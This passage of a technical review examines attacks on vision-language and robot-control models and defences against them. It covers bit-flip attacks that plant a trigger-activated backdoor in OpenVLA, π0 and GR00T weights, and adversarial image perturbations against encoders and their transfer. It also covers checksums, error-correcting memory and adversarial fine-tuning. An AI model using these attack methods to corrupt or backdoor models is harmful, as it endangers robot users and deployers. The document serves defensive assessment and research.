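| Other added objects | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Red mug | 97.2% | 9.9% |

These figures are for the Spatial tasks. The attack also worked on the other three task sets and on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which uses flow matching. GR00T's success on the Spatial tasks fell from 95.0 to 7.5 per cent with the trigger, again after 68 flips. Other flow-matching models may therefore not need as many flips as π0 and π0.5, especially if they have 16-bit weights, where one flip can change a weight far more.

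Gao and colleagues had tried to build a checkerboard trigger into the 8-bit OpenVLA, but after 10 to 30 bit flips the robot failed with or without the pattern. Zhao and colleagues may have succeeded because they searched for the two groups of flips separately. When they searched for both together, the attack's success rate was below 1 per cent by their measure.

The trigger isn't perfectly selective. Orange mugs lowered success to between 65 and 83 per cent, so a tester who varies the objects in a scene might notice something odd. The attack also requires 68 exact flips, and Zhao and colleagues report no hardware trial. Reducing the first group from 60 flips to 30 still brought success with the trigger below 10 per cent, but that version needs 38 flips in total.

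### Which component is the most fragile?

No published measurement seems to compare the vision encoder, connector and language backbone under the same fault budget. Coalson and colleagues changed only the denoiser, Zhao and colleagues mainly the connector, and Wang and colleagues only the backbone. Gao and colleagues' search on π0 selected weights in the part that generates movements, but this doesn't show how much damage the same number of flips would do elsewhere. *FlipLLM* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) cut LLaVA 1.6's score from 78 per cent to almost zero with seven flips. The method first picks the most sensitive layer and then searches only there, so it wasn't designed to compare components.

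An assessor can compare the components in software, on an isolated copy of the product. The assessor corrupts one component at a time, leaving the others intact, and uses the same number of chosen bit flips, the same search effort and the same final score for each. As a control, the assessor makes an equal number of random flips at the same bit positions in the same component.

Tests of accidental faults need a different budget, with bit flips allocated in proportion to each component's size, because a larger component takes up more memory and so receives more faults. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 6.7 billion weights in its backbone, 0.3 billion in its encoder and 21 million in its connector, so about 95 per cent of random faults would hit the backbone and 0.3 per cent the connector. The connector could therefore be the most fragile component per flip and still cause very few of the accidental failures.

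### Guarding a few weights or all of them

If a few weights cause most of the damage, an operator might protect only those. Gao and colleagues tested this by excluding the protected weights and repeating the attacker's search, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. In the table, a large deviation means a change of more than 0.5 in the movement.

| Protected part | Share of weights | Task success after chosen flips | Flips needed for a large deviation |
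|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% after 3 | 3 |
| Action head | 2.3% | not reported | 3 |
| Random weights | 3.0% | 10% after 3 | not reported |
| One early backbone layer | 3.1% | 80% after 3, 83% after 10, 60% after 100 | not reported |
| That layer and the action head | 5.3% | not reported | 100 |
| First six backbone layers | 20.6% | not reported | 100 |

Protecting 3.1 per cent of the weights kept task success at 60 per cent after 100 bit flips, compared with 90 per cent without an attack. Protecting 5.3 per cent raised the number of flips needed to break the model from 3 to 100. These results use different measures and seem to come from different versions of OpenVLA, so they don't show that protecting more weights improved task success. The choice of weights mattered more than their number. Protecting only the action head, the obvious choice, didn't help because the attack targeted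 the early layer instead.

This defence doesn't suit every model. For π0, protecting 14 per cent of the part that generates movements didn't stop the attack, which corrupted other weights instead. The experiments also assume perfect protection, so an operator still needs a way to provide it.

One way to protect stored weights is error-correcting memory, which typically repairs one flipped bit in a small group and detects two. On the A6000, it slows inference by up to 10 per cent, according to Lin and colleagues, and takes up to 6.25 per cent of the memory, according to Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer's Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy*. That is up to 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card. Khalil and Hoque report that protecting the bits they had identified kept the accuracy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B at 69.8 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent without protection.

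However, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used a stronger attack to defeat error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards in August 2026, and used an ordinary program to take full control of the host computer. Three flips in one group can escape detection, according to CyberInsider, although the attack also made an A6000 reset about once every two hours. NVIDIA says the same method caused no flips on the devices it tested with two other memory types, GDDR6X and HBM2e. Error correction is still worth having, but an operator with an affected card should also avoid sharing it with untrusted users and treat unexplained resets as a possible attack.

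Checksums can detect changes that the memory hardware misses. The operator records a short value for each block of weights and recomputes it while the model runs. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would take about 0.9 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. Covering only the most sensitive 5.3 per cent of the weights would take about 46 megabytes. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) avoids the extra storage by putting parity bits in the lowest bits of the weights, which hardly affect accuracy. A parity bit records whether the number of ones is odd or even, so it misses any even number of flips.

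None of these studies measures how long repeated checks take, but memory speed sets a lower limit. An A6000 can read at most 768 gigabytes a second, so one pass over 7 gigabytes of weights takes at least 9 milliseconds. OpenVLA makes about six movements a second, or one every 167 milliseconds. Checking all the weights before each movement would therefore add at least 5 per cent to the time each movement takes. Checking less often would take less time overall but let the robot act for longer on corrupted weights.

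For video generators, Coalson and colleagues suggest clipping internal values that fall outside their normal range, which adds less overhead. This could catch the enormous numbers that bfloat16 faults produce. It would be less reliable for 8-bit weights, because a bit flip can leave the weight inside its normal range. With a scale of 0.01, a clean weight can range from −1.28 to 1.27, so a corrupted value of −1.23 would not stand out.

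When a check fails, the operator should stop the model and reload the weights from a verified file. This corrects the flipped bits but doesn't remove their cause. Keeping a copy of the corrupted weights helps the operator find out what happened. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) describes a tool for language models that locates the fault by comparing a damaged model's outputs and internal states with those of a clean copy.

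## Measuring whether damage to one component changes the final output

Any test that measures only the component can overestimate or underestimate the damage to the system's final output, because a large disturbance to the component may leave that output intact and a tiny one may ruin it.

### Driving research met the problem first

The camera software in a self-driving car usually contains a detector, which finds objects in each frame, and a tracker, which links the detections over time. Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, so the tracker keeps a record of each object for a while after it was last detected. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that an attack had to succeed against the detector over 98 per cent of the time to affect the tracker, which no existing attack did. They then designed an attack that took the tracker into account.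 It succeeded almost every time with three altered frames on average, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on a car's detector change how the car drives. They printed altered STOP signs from earlier research, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then used those detection rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack had a 71.2 per cent success rate against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a STOP sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

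The attacks worked best at long range, when the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 miles an hour it needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker registered the sign before the car had to brake. If each miss were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 120,000 sequences. The simulation dropped detections at random, but a detector that misses a real altered sign in one frame may well miss it in the next, because the frames look alike, so the result of zero may be somewhat optimistic.

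The figure of 71.2 per cent also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and this detector never found even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. The average miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4 per cent. Testing the unaltered sign as a control would have revealed most of the problem without a simulated car.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size and the car's braking distance, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero). As with the tracker, the later components kept the damage from changing the final output until an attacker took them into account.

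Testing whole systems has since become more common, although *AD²* (2026), which studies attacks on complete driving agents, still describes most earlier work as testing single modules or subtasks in isolation. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a real car, but under simulated natural conditions rather than attacks. They applied 72 disturbances, such as rain, glare, blur and sensor noise, to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre street.

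Some camera disturbances that looked mild on the recordings led to lane departures or collisions on the road, while others that badly affected the model's scores had little visible effect on the driving. An average can hide a few large steering errors, and on the road each error changes what the camera sees next. For LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, detection losses were more consistent but still predicted driving failures poorly. The study covered only one street and two driving systems, but it shows both parts of the objection on a physical machine.

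### Recording the change at every interface

An interface is a point where one component passes its output to the next. LLaVA-1.5 has one after the vision encoder and another after the connector. It is also worth recording the backbone's last internal state before it writes the first word. If *z_k* is the output at interface *k*, the relative change is

$$r_k = \frac{\|z_k(x+\delta)-z_k(x)\|}{\|z_k(x)\|}$$

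Each component's output has its own scale, so dividing by the size of the clean output makes *r* roughly comparable across interfaces. If *r* is 0.8 after the connector but only 0.1 in the backbone's last state, the backbone has greatly reduced the relative change. An *r* of 0.1 may still be enough to change a word in the answer, so the test also has to check the answer itself.

1. Run the clean image with settings that make the model repeat its answers exactly. Save the output at each interface, the answer, and the probability that the model gives to that answer.
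2. Run the attacked image and compute *r* at each interface. Record the new answer and the new probability of the old one, which can fall a long way before the answer changes.
3. Repeat with random pixel noise at the full perturbation budget.
4. Go back to the clean image and add a random change directly to the encoder's output, scaled to give the same *r* there as the attack.
5. Ask the question again without any image.
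6. Score all the answers by rules chosen before the test.

Pixel noise usually moves the encoder's output much less than an attack does, so it can't show how the later components handle a shift as large as the attack's. Step 4 tests this with a random shift of the same size. If the answer survives the random shift but not the attack, the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. If both ruin the answer, any fault that moves the encoder's output that far is dangerous, including one caused by corrupted weights.

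| Encoder's output | Answer | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | Wrong | The damage got through | Whether a random shift of the same size does the same |
| Large change | Still right | Later components ignored the damage, or the question didn't need the image | The answer without an image, and the probability of the old answer |
| Small change | Wrong | A later component is very sensitive | Whether pixel noise has the same effect |
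| Small change | Still right | The attack may have failed | A much larger budget |

### One shift, two verdicts

The entries "wrong" and "still right" depend on a scoring rule. In an invented example, a photograph shows a red mug, and the model describes it as "A red mug on a table." An attacker tries to make the model say "A kettle." The attack causes a relative change of 0.8 at the encoder, compared with 0.1 for random noise, and the model now says "A red kettle on a wooden table."

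Two testers can reach opposite conclusions from the same encoder output and the same answer if they define a successful attack differently. One counts an attack as successful only if the answer matches the target exactly. Because the answer has extra words, this tester records a failed attack and reports that the model is robust. The other checks whether the answer still names the object in the photograph. It doesn't, so this tester reports that the model is vulnerable.

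Exact match measures how precisely an attacker can control the output, which matters if a program acts on particular words. The other rule measures whether a user would be misled. A report should give both results, along with the share of answers that contain the attacker's chosen object. Scoring any change of wording as damage overcounts successful attacks, because it would include a harmless rewording such as "A red cup on a table".

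### Does the language model hide the damage?

In *Corrupted but Correct* (October 2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues reported an attack whose measured success depended on the scoring rule. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 200 COCO photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, aiming for the caption "A coconut." The first stage of the attack used only the vision encoder, and the second refined the perturbation through the whole model. The exact-match success rate was 0.0 per cent, but the word "coconut" appeared in the model's free descriptions of 38 of the images.

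To see what happened in between, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal state as if it were the final one and ranks all 152,064 vocabulary entries. If an attack targeting "coconut" moves that word from rank 14,000 to rank 9,000, the internal state has moved towards the target. The table shows the average change in rank just after the connector, which this model's developers call a merger, and in the last layer of the language backbone.

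| Encoder stage of the attack | "Coconut" in the description | Images | Movement after the connector | Movement in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Yes | 38 | 5,724 places closer | 3,754 places closer |
| Succeeded | No | 9 | 2,274 places closer | 3,232 places closer |
| Failed | Not used to define the group | 153 (50 measured) | 3,619 places closer | 1,580 places further away |

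Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output shifts by a comparable amount whether or not the attack works, and that the language model determines whether it succeeds. The attack succeeded more often on trucks and trains than on images the model can describe confidently, such as those of birds and beds, where the model's priors override the damage. They add that defending the encoder alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. Tests of hardened encoders can check this claim directly.

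The table supports this less well than the paper suggests. The shift after the connector was more than 50 per cent larger for the 38 images than for the 50, so "comparable" overstates the similarity. The 153 "resistant" images are also the ones where the encoder stage failed to reach its target. When it succeeded, "coconut" appeared in 38 of 47 descriptions (81 per cent), which suggests that the encoder stage matters a great deal. The encoder stage succeeded with no sign of the target in the answer for only nine images. In those nine, the last layer had still moved towards "coconut", so active suppression doesn't explain why the word was missing.

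One measurement looks faulty because the rank of "coconut" after the word "A" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, attacked or clean. Arokiaraj and colleagues call this an architectural constant, but a prediction that depended on the image should differ at least slightly between a bird and a truck. The exact-match rate of zero comes from the same step, so it also needs rechecking. The warning about scoring rules still holds, because the 38 descriptions don't depend on that measurement.

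The paper acknowledges other limits. It covers one model and one target caption, and its evidence about the backbone is correlational because the researchers couldn't replace internal states to test causation. It also compares attacked images with clean images, not with random noise of the same size. Masking by the language model is a real possibility, but this study doesn't show how common it is. It clearly doesn't happen in every attack, since VEAttack eliminated nearly all of LLaVA's caption score by attacking only the encoder.

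### Information the model has but doesn't use

An encoder's output can change without losing information. One way to check for a loss is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the image from a component's output. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes to name the main object in a photograph from the output of the encoder, the connector and the language backbone, and compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that a probe was using information from the model and hadn't just learned the task.

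They then added noise, blur and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard image collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after.

| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on backbone | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |
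| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |

The written answers lost the least accuracy, or tied for the least, but Chandhok and colleagues warn that this makes the end of the system look much more robust than it is. BLIP-2 named the object correctly in only 38 per cent of clean photographs, so it had little accuracy to lose. In LLaVA-1.5, a probe of the encoder's output for corrupted photographs still reached 90.8 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the model's own answers achieved on clean ones. Much of the information that the corruption removed was not being used in the answers anyway.

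Guessing from the question doesn't explain the stability here, because Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, got only 8.7 per cent right without the photographs, compared with 6.6 per cent expected by chance. Whether a language model's guesses can hide damage therefore depends on the questions, and a tester can check this by running the questions without images.

Chandhok and colleagues also call the connector the least robust part, but in LLaVA-1.5 it lost only half a point more than the encoder. A probe's accuracy can also fall for reasons other than lost information. A probe trained only on clean images may fail on features that the corruption has shifted, even though a probe trained on corrupted images would read them correctly.

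In *Encoded but Unused*, another study from October, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) quantified the difference. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. If a model says a red traffic light is "green", either nothing in its visual tokens indicated red, or something did and the model didn't use it in its answer.

The VELens probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens in every layer of the backbone. It checks whether the right word, such as "red", ranks above competitors such as "green" and "blue". A second probe checks whether the tokens show the object itself. If both probes find evidence, the error counts as "encoded but unused". By this test, 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's fell into that category.

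Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive bounds. If *μ* is the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, the lower bound is

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise})}$$

Both probabilities are calculated over the model's errors, and the noise covers the object in question. The probe found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of LLaVA's errors. If it always found none when the evidence was missing, at most 15.6 per cent of the errors could be due to missing evidence. If the probe sometimes reports evidence by mistake, the share could be higher, so the bound divides 15.6 per cent by the rate at which the probe finds nothing after noise is added. The published figures imply a rate of about 69.3 per cent, and 0.156/0.693 is 0.225, so at most 22.5 per cent of the errors could be due to missing evidence.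 This gives a lower bound of 77.5 per cent on the share with some other cause. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0 per cent.

The bound assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does after the noise is applied. This assumption could fail if the probe detected a banana and output yellow even though the model had encoded no colour. The lower bound would then be too high.

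Veikherman and colleagues also increased the backbone's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors with evidence and 12 per cent of those without. The difference supports the distinction, but most errors in both groups remained. Because the probe reads the image's tokens inside the backbone, it can't show whether missing evidence was lost in the encoder or in the connector.

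One probing study used noise, blur and snow, and the other used ordinary errors, so neither involved an attack. An attack is designed to replace the evidence in the encoder's output, so the share of "encoded but unused" errors could be much lower under attack. A tester could apply the same kind of probe to attacked images, but would first have to check that the probe still works on them, because a perturbation that causes errors in the model may also cause errors in the probe.

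### When a second component limits the damage

In LLaVA, the backbone gets all its information about the image from one encoder. In other systems, a second component also processes the image directly. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderation tool in which the Segment Anything Model divides an image into regions. The tool then covers parts of the image, uses Qwen2.5-VL to assess how harmful the rest looks, and combines the assessments into a map of the harmful objects.

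In a test on 100 images with a budget of 8/255, an attack on the segmentation model's encoder cut the share of harmful objects with clean outlines by 48.97 per cent. The precision of the final map fell by only 9.03 per cent, and recall, the share of harmful objects included in the map, rose by 3.07 per cent. The vision-language model receives the image's pixels instead of the damaged features, so it could still recognise what the image showed.

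The scoring rule probably helped as well. The map counts as finding an object if it covers at least half of the object, which a mask that spills into the background can easily do. Hang and colleagues report that the attack blended the objects into their surroundings. This damage is slight for a moderator who only wants to know that an image contains a weapon, but serious for one who wants to blur the weapon and nothing else.

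They also attacked the vision-language model separately, and the final scores stayed about the same. They attribute this to covering and resizing the image, which disrupts the perturbation before it reaches that model. The attack wasn't designed to account for those steps, so the result is little evidence of how the tool would perform against an attacker who knows the whole tool.

No reported experiment attacked both components with the same perturbation, so the results show that each can make up for damage to the other, but not that the pair would withstand a joint attack. A joint attack should be harder because it must achieve two goals within one perturbation budget, but nobody has measured how much harder it is for this tool. The driving studies are a reason for caution, since the tracker's protection disappeared once an attack took it into account.

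A second component can correct the first only if it has its own route to the image and enough influence on the final output. OpenVLA's two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, receive the image separately, but both feed the same connector, and no later component checks one against the other. A tester can measure how much protection this arrangement gives by running the interface test with DINOv2 disturbed alone, then SigLIP alone, then both.

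### What output-only benchmarks can locate

Benchmarks of image corruption usually record only a model's answers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models under 133 corrupted settings. Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy on the MMBench question set by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points, and turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3.

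This shows which distortions are harmful, but not which component fails. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that it is the encoder, because it cuts an image into patches and glass blur disturbs the structure within them. But the scores would look the same if the encoder handled the distortions well and the connector or backbone failed.

The benchmark's most useful feature for component testing is its no-image baseline. It expresses each loss as a share of what the image contributed:

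$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy without an image}}$$

On average, images added 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, more academic questions. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, accuracy was 31.5 per cent with images and about 24 per cent without. An encoder that passed on nothing useful would therefore cost about seven points. A tester who used those questions could easily conclude that a ruined encoder was robust, so it makes sense to choose questions that the model can't answer without the image. (A misleading image can do more harm than no image, and in two settings one did.)

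Bench-C measures the probabilities behind each answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built it from 849 multiple-choice questions and tested 13 models on them under 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Across all the tests, 12.0 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8 per cent from wrong to right. Accuracy alone would show a loss of 7.2 points, although 16.9 per cent of answers had changed between right and wrong.

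Some answers stayed right, but the model's confidence in them fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. This loss was small for the typical question, though it may be much larger for some. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers tend to change under corruption, so these rates will be higher than in ordinary use. They also found that blur did the most damage to answers that had been right. They suspect that the model handles fine detail poorly, but say this result doesn't prove an internal mechanism.

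Testers can still use such benchmarks to decide where to look. If a model fails under mild glass blur but copes with severe darkening, the tester can run the interface test on both distortions. If glass blur moves the encoder's output much further than darkening does, the encoder is probably the weak point. If both move it equally far, the difference in performance must come from the direction of the shift or from how the later components handle it. Probes on the encoder and connector can help to distinguish between these two causes.

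## Hardening components by adversarial training

If the tests show that the vision encoder is the weak point, the most direct repair is adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder on altered pictures. The training repeatedly searches for the most harmful perturbation and adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. Of the two standard methods for CLIP, TeCoA defines harm as CLIP assigning the altered picture to the wrong class, while FARE defines it as the picture's encoding moving away from the one the original encoder gave the unaltered picture.

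Most later methods also focus on the encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists ten defences that involve training. Six retrain only the image encoder, one retrains the image and text encoders, one trains the whole model, and two adjust only the text prompts.

### TeCoA: training with labels

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2023. It treats CLIP as a classifier. For each class in the ImageNet collection, CLIP's text encoder *T* turns a phrase such as "a photo of a mug" into a list of numbers. CLIP then chooses the class whose list points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's encoding. If *e_θ* is the encoder in training, *t_k* the phrase for class *k* and *y_i* the correct class of picture *x_i*, the objective is

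$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log \frac{\exp(s_{i,y_i})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{i,k})}, \qquad s_{i,k} = \cos\big(e_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, T(t_k)\big)$$

The loss is small when the embedding of the altered mug image is still closer to the embedding of "a photo of a mug" than to those of the other phrases. The text encoder stays frozen.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why TeCoA is poorly suited to a model like LLaVA. First, the training only protects the distinctions between ImageNet's classes, so it can distort features that matter for anything else, such as the writing on the mug. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an encoding. Training could double the length of every encoding without changing the loss, but LLaVA's connector uses the actual values and would receive input unlike anything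 it was trained on.

### FARE: training without labels

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid both problems. It uses no labels and no text, and compares the new encoder with a frozen copy of the original, *e₀*:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|e_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - e_0(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The loss trains the new encoder to keep its output for an altered picture close to the old encoder's output for the clean one. It also covers clean pictures, since *δ* = 0 is within the perturbation budget. If the loss is close to zero, the new encoder gives almost the same output as the old one on every clean training picture. The connector and language backbone were already trained on the old encoder's output, so developers can replace the encoder without changing the rest of the model.

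For CLIP's use as a classifier, Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much the replacement can change. For any phrase *t*,

$$\big|\cos(e_\theta(x),T(t)) - \cos(e_0(x),T(t))\big| \le \frac{2}{\|e_0(x)\|}\,\big\|e_\theta(x)-e_0(x)\big\|$$

If the original encoding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away from it, the picture's similarity to any phrase changes by at most 0.1.

The argument is less complete for LLaVA. Mei and colleagues describe FARE's loss as acting on the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens, which the loss affects only indirectly. The loss also never reaches zero in practice. The evidence that the new encoder works in LLaVA without retraining is therefore experimental, and the clean scores show a good but imperfect fit.

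The method is cheap. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2 per cent of the computation that went into training CLIP.

### What LLaVA gains and what it pays

Mei and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran their encoder-only attack with a budget of 8/255, twice the budget used to train TeCoA and FARE. The table gives CIDEr caption scores on COCO. The last three columns show which encoder the attack used to compute the perturbations.

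| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Built against CLIP | Built against TeCoA | Built against FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

When each encoder is tested with an attack built against it, FARE looks clearly better than TeCoA. FARE lowers the score on clean pictures by 13.1 points and raises the score under attack from 3.7 to 48.6. TeCoA lowers the clean score by 27.2 points and raises the score under attack to only 25.3.

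But FARE's score of 48.6 overstates its robustness. Images perturbed to attack TeCoA cut the FARE model's score to 25.1 with the same budget. The search on FARE's own tokens could have found those perturbations but didn't, so it missed at least 30 per cent of the possible damage. In the worst column, the two hardened encoders are equally robust, and FARE's advantage is its higher score on clean images.

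(The TeCoA model seems to do slightly better on pictures built against CLIP than on clean ones. The two scores come from different sets of pictures, so a gap of a few points means little.)

An attacker with access to the whole model does even more damage. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, a whole-model attack with a budget of only 4/255 cut the caption score to 40.9 for the FARE model, 35.3 for the TeCoA model and 3.1 for the original model.

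Training with a smaller perturbation budget preserves more performance on clean pictures but gives less protection. A FARE encoder trained at 2/255 had a caption score of 109.9 on clean pictures, compared with 102.4 for the one trained at 4/255, but it scored only 31.0 under the whole-model attack at 4/255. The loss on clean pictures also depends on the task. The encoder trained at 4/255 lost 11 per cent of the caption score but 26 per cent of the accuracy at reading text in pictures (TextVQA). A company that uses LLaVA to read invoices would therefore lose much more performance for the same protection than one that uses it to describe holiday photographs.

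The protection was strongest against an attacker who wanted one exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 search steps and a budget of 4/255. The attack succeeded every time against the original encoder and never against FARE trained at that budget. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent. An attack counted as successful only if the exact target appeared in the answer, so other wrong descriptions counted as failed attacks.

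Classification scores are a poor guide for choosing LLaVA's encoder. Fu and Zhang compare TeCoA and FARE on nine image datasets, using a smaller CLIP and an attack budget of 1/255. On every dataset, TeCoA was more accurate under attack and FARE was more accurate on clean images. TeCoA averaged 21 per cent under attack and 34 per cent on clean images, compared with 18 and 47 per cent for FARE. The original CLIP averaged 2 per cent under attack and 60 per cent on clean images. A developer who chose by accuracy under attack would pick TeCoA, which gives LLaVA worse captions on clean images and no clear gain under attack.

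### A robust encoder is also a better attack tool

Adversarial images built against the ordinary CLIP hardly affect the FARE model, which still scores 100.4, but those built against FARE lower the ordinary model's score from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues compare this to a Möbius band because a stronger defence also gives attackers a stronger starting point.

Mei and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary encoder reacts to faint, fine-grained patterns that other encoders don't respond to, and a search against it soon finds one. A hardened encoder ignores those patterns, so the search has to disturb the content of the picture more deeply, and other encoders respond to those changes too. To support this, they tracked how far the patch tokens moved over 100 steps of the attack. Perturbations built against FARE moved CLIP's tokens far, starting early in the search, while those built against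 CLIP barely moved FARE's.

The measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, since they show how far the tokens moved, not what kind of pattern moved them. Attacks may also transfer between CLIP, TeCoA and FARE simply because the models are closely related, as TeCoA and FARE both started from CLIP's weights. Tests on models with other encoders make it less likely that this fully explains the transfer. At a budget of 16/255, pictures built against FARE cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 8.9, while pictures built against CLIP cut it only to 55.2. For Qwen-VL, pictures built against FARE cut the score from 138.5 to 101.4, and those built against CLIP cut it to 131.2.

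An attacker who doesn't know which version of CLIP a product uses has good reason to build the attack against TeCoA, since none of the three LLaVA models scored above 25.3 on pictures built that way. The public release of a robust encoder therefore raises the risk for products that keep the ordinary one. Testers can learn almost nothing from pictures built against the old encoder about how well a hardened one would resist a new attack. The same doubt applies to the gains that Long and colleagues reported for SAM.

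### From class names to captions

Work in 2026 has tried to train the encoder with more information than a list of class names. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses more detailed text to build the training attacks, so that the attacks still work when the wording changes slightly, and reports a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine the ideas behind FARE and TeCoA. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a second one that uses full captions. The second loss pulls the altered picture's encoding towards that of its own caption and away from that of the most similar caption belonging to another picture. In one example at a budget of 2/255, LLaVA with a FARE encoder described a crane lifting concrete as a giraffe in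 front of a building, while LLaVA with the DAFT encoder described it correctly. Wang and colleagues report better robustness than FARE in classification, captioning and question answering. The DAFT encoder still fits into LLaVA without retraining the other components. However, their main results use a budget of 2/255, and FARE's weaknesses are clearest at larger budgets.

### Large robust encoders and the end of the drop-in replacement

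All of these methods depend on keeping the new encoder close to the old one. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They drop the requirement and retrain LLaVA's connector and language backbone around an encoder that was robust from the start.

Training LLaVA again for every candidate would be expensive, so they first run a cheaper diagnostic. It has three steps:

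1. Train a single matrix that converts the candidate's output into CLIP's, leaving both encoders unchanged.
2. Use the converted output with CLIP's text encoder to classify pictures from classes the matrix wasn't trained to name.
3. Attack those pictures at 1/255 and measure the accuracy that remains.

A candidate that does well has kept the kind of information that CLIP shares with language, and has kept it under attack. (The paper describes the first step with a cosine loss in the main text and a squared distance in the appendix, so anyone repeating it should try both.)

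AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did best on the diagnostic. Both are large encoders that were trained adversarially on images and captions from the web and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA with several of these encoders, and with two called AdvXLCLIP that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The next table shows some of the results. The ensemble attack works through the whole model, uses several correct answers and attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision.

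| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, APGD at 8/255 | Captions, ensemble at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet, after ordinary CLIP training | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL-G | web pictures and captions, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 72.2 | 45.3 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
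| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pictures and captions | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
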